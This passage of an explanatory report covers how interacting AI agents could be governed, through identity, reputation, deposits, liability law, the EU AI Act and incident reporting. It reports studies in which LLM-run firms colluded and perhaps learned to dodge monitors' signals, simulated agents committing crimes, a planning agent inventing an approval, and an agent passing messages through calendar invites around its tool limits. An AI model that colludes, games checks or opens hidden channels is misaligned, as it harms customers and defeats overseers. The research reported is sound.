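Agents increasingly depend on public tools, and an attacker who compromises a popular one can harm many companies that have no dealings with one another. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI authorship doesn't make a tool unsafe, but it may mean that no person has reviewed it. Tool publishers can sign their releases so that agents can check where a tool came from, and agents can treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted.

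### Reporting and reversing harm

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the most agreement on credentials that identify agents. Systems for detecting and repairing harm are less mature.

Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report incidents they witness, including misconduct by agents that people run on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them. But attackers could flood such a system with convincing false reports. Requiring each reporter to have a verified identity would make this harder.

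A company whose agent places a mistaken order wants to be able to cancel it, but a supplier can't plan its stock if customers' agents often cancel. Easy cancellation could also make companies less careful about supervising their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance in which the company pays part of each loss, so that it still has a reason to prevent mistakes.

No single operator can stop a fault that spreads across several marketplaces. Reid and colleagues found no body that had brought operators together to plan a joint halt. It is also unclear whether an operator that stopped trading would have legal protection.

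### Reputation and cheap identities

A reputation system records how agents have behaved. MIT's Project NANDA is developing a registry that would list agents along with measures of their accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Such measures are useful only if the reports behind them are honest.

Suppose 40 real customers give the fraudulent server seller an average of 2 stars out of 5. The seller then registers 400 false identities and uses each one to give itself 5 stars, which raises its average to 4.7. If the rating system linked all 400 identities to one owner and counted their ratings as a single review, the average would be 2.1.

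Creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. This isn't evidence of fraud, since people can have good reasons to run many agents, but it makes the number of agents endorsing something a poor measure of how many people do.

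One remedy is to give each person a single root credential and require all their agents to be linked to it. Reid and colleagues caution that the usual checks, such as identity documents or phone numbers, are hard to scale.

Honest ratings can also mislead. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. An agent can also behave well on small deals and then cheat on a large one, so fifty successful $100 orders don't show that a seller will deliver $10,000 worth of servers.

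Certificates from an outside inspector may also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one.

### Making misconduct costly

Some researchers want to govern agents mainly through incentives. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose controlled markets for agents. Their proposal addresses the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of specialised agents, which tests of individual agents might miss. They think the markets would also be useful for less capable systems.

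Agents would trade in an environment connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored gateways. Each agent would need an identity linked to a verified legal owner and would pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool. Trained human overseers could also intervene.

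The market could charge agents for costs they impose on others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text. It could also charge a fee of a tenth of a cent per message. Ten messages would then cost one cent, but the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have cost $2,400. If trading became unstable, circuit breakers could raise fees, slow down particular agents or pause the whole market.

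Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a simple condition for deterring an agent that cares only about profit:

p × S ≥ gain from misconduct

Here p is the probability that misconduct leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. If a seller could gain $10,000 by taking payment and not delivering, and the overseer caught half of such frauds, the deposit would have to be at least $20,000. Deposits have an advantage over reputation when new identities are easy to create, because a fraudster has to put down another deposit for each one. But a small, honest supplier might not be able to set aside $20,000.

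Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that a market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every gateway that allows this is also a route for harm, and people may be unable to check the gateways as fast as agents trade. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win more business. They suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more. These would work only if customers could trust them, which TRUSTe's history suggests is not guaranteed.

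### Written bans and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether penalties work better than instructions. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by each taking one product, as in the earlier example of market division. The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions, using six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

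In one condition, the firms had no rules against collusion. In a second, their instructions prohibited colluding, dividing markets and restricting output to raise prices. In the third, software monitored the public market data for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could reduce their penalties by competing again.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
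|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, with 40 severe cases compared with 45 without it. Enforcement reduced the number to five. The firms did not simply obey from the start, since the software issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 games.

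The result probably overstates how much competition improved. The software penalised firms for specialising in one product and dominating its market, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those signs. Total profit fell by 16%, which is consistent with harder competition, but the fines also reduced profit. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice each round explaining their status and how to recover from penalties, so regular feedback may explain some of the difference.

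The researchers recognise that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. They published their rules in full, which lets a firm check why it was fined but also shows it how far it can go without being fined. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the limits that trigger circuit breakers, but then a firm can't easily tell whether a penalty is fair. A market could publish its rules and penalties but show the exact limits only to an independent auditor.

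### When penalties fail

The agents in that experiment pursued profit, so fines worked against their goal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested penalties in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, vote and talk, but also punch, threaten, steal and set fire to buildings. One agent's profile included an instruction to create conflict through physical confrontations.

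Over five runs, the agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement. When the system punished reported crimes, they committed 267 if proof was uncertain and 260 if a signed record proved every valid report. The agent with the violent profile committed most of the crimes, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a disadvantage. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. Penalties may therefore have restrained those nine, but victims reported few crimes and there were few runs.

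Software that blocked crimes before they happened reduced their number to zero in every run. Prevention works whatever an agent's goals are, but only against actions the software can recognise. A payment system can reject an $18,000 purchase when the limit is $10,000, but it can't detect from the form of a message that a seller is lying about its stock.

A marketplace can still prevent some fraud without detecting lies. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated 18 agents that had to trade three goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. The best of eight arrangements let agents hand a trade to a neutral mediator that could complete both sides. The most effective hostile agent the researchers developed reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued. With a similar service, the company buying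 servers could keep its $9,000 until the supplier had delivered.

### When the platform cheats

The mediator in that simulation was designed to be honest. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the central system. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents.

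The other organisations' agents kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same attempts at cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

The researchers made the host cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often real platforms would cheat. Two of the researchers also designed the record-keeping protocol, and the agents had no way to attack it. The clearest lesson is that companies shouldn't count on their agents to notice or resist an unfair platform.

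A shared record also doesn't limit a platform's other powers, such as setting fees or excluding competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that a company that earns money from advertising might design a protocol that makes advertisements hard for agents to block. If leading suppliers adopt incompatible identity systems, their customers may find it hard to switch suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxing excessive accumulation of computing power, but a tax wouldn't prevent a platform from favouring its own agents.

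### Privacy and agents that do not join

Linking every agent to a person would make fraud harder but could expose whistleblowers and people with dangerous enemies. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and reveal them only in defined circumstances, such as a criminal investigation. That would keep the identities from the public, but a leak at the intermediary could expose many people at once.

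*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering all agents in advance or constantly revealing their identities. Investigators place distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its own records for that text. In tests on real agents, this worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection. The method only works if the supplier cooperates, and an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computer may have no supplier with records to search.

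Voluntary rules for identifying the owners of agents can achieve only a limited amount. A marketplace can refuse to admit an agent without a verified owner, but nobody can impose that condition on the whole internet. People who intend to commit fraud are among the most likely to avoid registration. Honest companies may also delay registering, because an identity system is of little use until others recognise it.

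Chan and colleagues point out that human approval and the ability to reverse actions are useful even if few organisations adopt them. The company buying servers could already require human approval for any new supplier, even if the seller's agent has no identity it can check.

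## Law, standards and responsibility for harm

Suppose a fish farm sells $50,000 of salmon to a supermarket chain. A haulier collects the fish and books space for it in a cold store. The haulier, the cold store and the supermarket each use an AI agent. The haulier's agent is allowed to delay a delivery by up to six hours to fill a lorry, and it delays the salmon by five. The cold store's agent gives away a booked space if the load is more than four hours late, so the salmon loses its space. The supermarket's agent cancels orders of fresh fish that have no confirmed storage, so it cancels this one and buys elsewhere. The salmon spoils. No agent malfunctioned, and each company's terms of business permitted what its agent did.

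The farm could try several branches of law to recover its money. If none of them fits, it bears the loss itself.

### Who pays when no agent malfunctioned

To win a negligence claim, the farm would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Each company can reply that its rule was sensible. The claim is much stronger if the haulier knew about the four-hour limit and still let its agent plan five-hour delays.

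*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents weaken both the user's control over what a system does and the developer's ability to foresee it, which courts rely on when deciding who is responsible for harm. But Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points out that companies will find it harder to call such risks unforeseeable once agents routinely deal with one another.

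The farm also has to prove who caused the loss. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, works most smoothly when a court can trace harm to identifiable people or companies. Nugteren cites a 2025 test in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Newer methods do better, but even perfect logs wouldn't settle the salmon case, because they would show only that the fish would have survived if any one of the three rules had been different.

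The farm could instead sue an agent's developer. Shapira and colleagues describe two routes that legal scholars have suggested, product liability and unjust enrichment. Product liability requires a defect, and the farm could argue that a well-designed agent would ask a person before delaying fresh food. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, which suits cases where agents interact. But it compensates only individuals, so a company that owns the fish can't claim under it.

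Under unjust enrichment, a court makes a company give up profits it gained unfairly at someone else's expense. The farm would recover little this way, because a haulier that saved $200 on fuel would have gained far less than the farm lost.

Agency law normally makes employers answer for what their employees do at work. Courts treat an AI agent as an object and not as a legal person, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes choosing the analogy according to how the system behaved:

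- If a person used it as a simple tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply.
- If it planned the work together with a person, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
- If it drifted away from its task, courts can borrow the rule for employees who abandon their work for purposes of their own, along with strict product liability.

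Yao would use the log of what the person and the system did to find where they departed from the authorised task. This could work well when an agent departs from its task, but the three agents in the salmon case never did.

*Operational Agency* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in its method of tracing blame, which centres on a developer, a user and an agent. An agent on a platform such as Moltbook may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents, and it may then be impossible to trace the harm to any one person's choices.

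Contract law can help the most, but only if the companies use it before something goes wrong. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The farm could have required the haulier to pay for fish that spoiled after a delay of more than two hours. Instead, it accepted terms that allowed the delay, and it has no contract with the cold store, so it would probably have to bear the loss.

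Insurance may not fill the gap. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that several large business insurers were looking to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks.

Companies also disagree about who in a single agent's supply chain should pay for the harm it causes. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a report from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, draws on interviews with people at AI developers, other technology companies and research organisations. Model developers wanted responsibility to fall on those closest to where the agent acts, because developers often can't see what their customers' agents are doing. Customers objected that developers design the safeguards and determine how agents can be used.

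A report by India's central bank suggests a simpler rule for finance, under which regulated firms would remain liable for their customers' losses. A customer would then need to sue only the bank, which could try to recover the money from others. A similar rule for freight would make the haulier pay the farm. Victims would not have to work out how the agents interacted, but the rule could ruin a small company that had little power to prevent the harm, and one researcher told Mohanty that "the last person holding the bag should not automatically be held responsible".

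### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mainly tries to prevent losses, whereas liability law applies after they happen. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the strictest duties, the National Law Review reports. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for the duty to report serious incidents.

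| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess that risk and report serious incidents | Already in force |
| Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems must manage risks, monitor the systems and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, must do the same | 2 August 2028 |

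High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Arranging a fish delivery would not normally count as high-risk, so most of the Act wouldn't apply to the three agents even after 2028. Nugteren warns that agents classed as lower risk can together create dangers that no provider has a duty to assess.

Article 72(2) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their system interacts with others once it is in use. But each provider sees only its own system's part in an interaction, and the Act has no mechanism for providers to combine what they find. A provider also cannot test its agent beforehand with every agent it might meet.

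Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 treat several agents as a single system if together they serve one high-risk purpose, such as deciding whether to grant a loan. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among agents. Nugteren welcomes this but notes that it doesn't cover agents under separate control that share no high-risk purpose.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which adamleonsmith summarises in a post of the same title, a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. If this is right, companies will need to record how their agents influence one another before using them for high-risk work.

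The duties already in force concern individual models. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting them, calls for providers to test whether a model tends to collude or miscoordinate. Such tests can miss what happens when models are combined. Nugteren cites a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, working together, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The study concerned deliberate misuse of combined models, so it provides little evidence about accidents. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticizes the Code for acknowledging risks that arise only between agents without giving guidance on reducing them.

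### Price fixing by software

Nugteren would leave collusion to competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices. EU law also prohibits this, along with looser coordination that it calls concerted practices. In general, sellers that independently follow one another's prices break neither law.

Agents that write down a minimum price, as Anthropic's agents did in a simulated market, leave the kind of evidence that courts look for, though a court would still have to decide whether their messages amount to an agreement between the companies that own them. Agents that match prices through a public listing leave no such evidence. Fernández Ashman and colleagues see the German petrol stations' pricing software as an example of this accountability gap.

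California passed a law in 2025 on pricing algorithms that two or more businesses share. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. The law makes it easier to pursue cases against sellers that use the same pricing tool, but it doesn't clearly cover separate agents that learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

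Competition law can also hinder safety work. A technology executive told Mohanty that fear of antitrust investigations was making it harder for companies to coordinate on standards.

### Reporting incidents

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the EU rule, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

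The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of this rule. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the incidents affected the EU and what the companies changed in response.

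California also passed a reporting law in 2025. It covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, though a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An attack that only steals data could therefore fall outside the law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

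From December 2027, the EU will require companies to report incidents with high-risk systems. They will have 2 to 15 days to do so, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to Jones Walker (2025). The Commission published draft guidance on reporting in September 2025, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the guidance for assuming that one system causes each incident through one event. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, by contrast, the harm built up through many tasks that each looked innocent.

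The law seems broader than the draft guidance. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* page defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. This wording could cover an agent that works as designed but contributes to a disaster through another agent. The Commission could therefore probably include interactions between agents by changing its guidance, without a new law.

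A harder problem is that no authority would receive a full account of an incident. Model providers report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and each provider describes only what appears in its own logs. The draft guidance also gives users and researchers no way to submit reports, although they may be the first to notice a pattern across several companies' agents.

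### Voluntary standards

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of the ten most serious security risks for AI agents in December 2025. More than 100 specialists contributed, according to OWASP (2025). *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), a draft of the list's entry on cascades, traces them to three causes: agents exchange unchecked messages, trust one another too readily, and get no feedback from an overseer that would stop an error.

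In their example, a planning agent invents the claim that "Finance approved mass refunds", and a second agent processes thousands of refunds. The draft recommends these controls between agents:

- Check each agent's output before another agent relies on it.
- Put independent software between the agent that plans and the agent that acts, to enforce the company's rules.
- Grant access to tools for one action at a time.
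- Require a second agent to approve critical actions.
- Keep earlier versions of agents' memory, so that the company can restore them after an error.

Henderson and Nagpal also warn that correcting false information may not end a cascade, because agents may already have saved plans based on it. These controls suit the refund case but would have helped less in the salmon case. SC Media reports that OWASP's list describes a cascading failure as the amplification of an initial defect, but the salmon spoiled without an initial defect, and every message between the three agents could have passed a check for accuracy.

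Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses the problem more directly. Nugteren notes that it includes system-wide risks that arise when agents interact, such as mistakes that spread quickly from one agent to others. Like the OWASP list, it is non-binding guidance.

When Mohanty wrote in March 2026, the US standards agency NIST had asked for comments on agent security, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had recently begun an initiative on standards for agents. Anthropic's response described an agent with no access to email that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A standard that only lists each agent's permitted tools would not cover this channel. Mohanty sees the greatest need for standards that identify agents and link their actions to someone responsible.

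### Proposals for assessing and supervising groups

Nugteren proposes requiring providers to test interactions wherever they can foresee that their agents will meet others. Providers would have to examine how an agent behaves under competition or conflicting instructions, though not with every possible partner. They would also have to say when they had not done this testing. In the salmon case, a joint test between the haulier and the cold store could have revealed that one company allowed six hours of delay and the other only four. The cost would be hard to justify for every small delivery, so the duty makes most sense where the possible harm is large.

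Mohanty wants risk assessments to trace harm through five levels: individuals, organisations, countries, society and international relations. In a hypothetical case, an attacker tricks a bank's onboarding agent into approving fake customers. The credit agent relies on those approvals to grant loans, and the transaction agent sends the money abroad. The fault in one agent thus leads to a loss for the bank and a cross-border crime. To make such chains traceable, Mohanty suggests recording each action and cryptographically linking each record to the previous one. The bank could require this of its own agents, but the three companies handling the salmon would first have to agree on a common format.

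Mohanty and Nugteren also differ on how to collect evidence. Mohanty prefers voluntary incident reports without punishment, which may encourage companies to be frank. Nugteren builds on the EU's mandatory reports and adds joint investigations and a way for outsiders to report suspected incidents. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to report voluntarily. Requiring companies to report, while preventing their reports from being used as admissions of guilt, would combine the advantages of both approaches.

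A more ambitious idea is to supervise AI somewhat as governments supervise finance. Banking supervisors check individual banks and also look for dangers that build up across the system, such as many banks holding the same risky assets. A supervisor of AI agents could similarly track how many hospitals or payment companies depend on one model. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk reports that several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support it. The proposed board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which can't force governments to follow its recommendations. A similar AI board could warn of shared weaknesses, but national regulators would have to act on its warnings.

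### The case for waiting

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write detailed rules yet. Companies still rarely design their agents to work with those of other organisations, so lawmakers would have to guess which failures will matter most. Early rules could also commit everyone to a poor technical standard. Mohanty considers voluntary commitments the most practical starting point because the technology is changing fast and companies don't agree on the right safeguards. Even Nugteren recommends testing standards in practice before making them binding.

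The counterargument is that waiting is also risky. Nugteren cites the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, in which governments that wait for stronger evidence of a risk may be unprepared for it. Systems of interacting agents may also be harder to change once many businesses depend on them. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify gaps in coordination that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions are in a position to close.

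The argument for waiting is strongest when applied to detailed design rules, and weakest for incident reporting. If the reason to wait is a lack of evidence, someone has to collect that evidence in the meantime. A requirement to report harm involving several companies' agents would help collect it without prescribing how anyone builds them.
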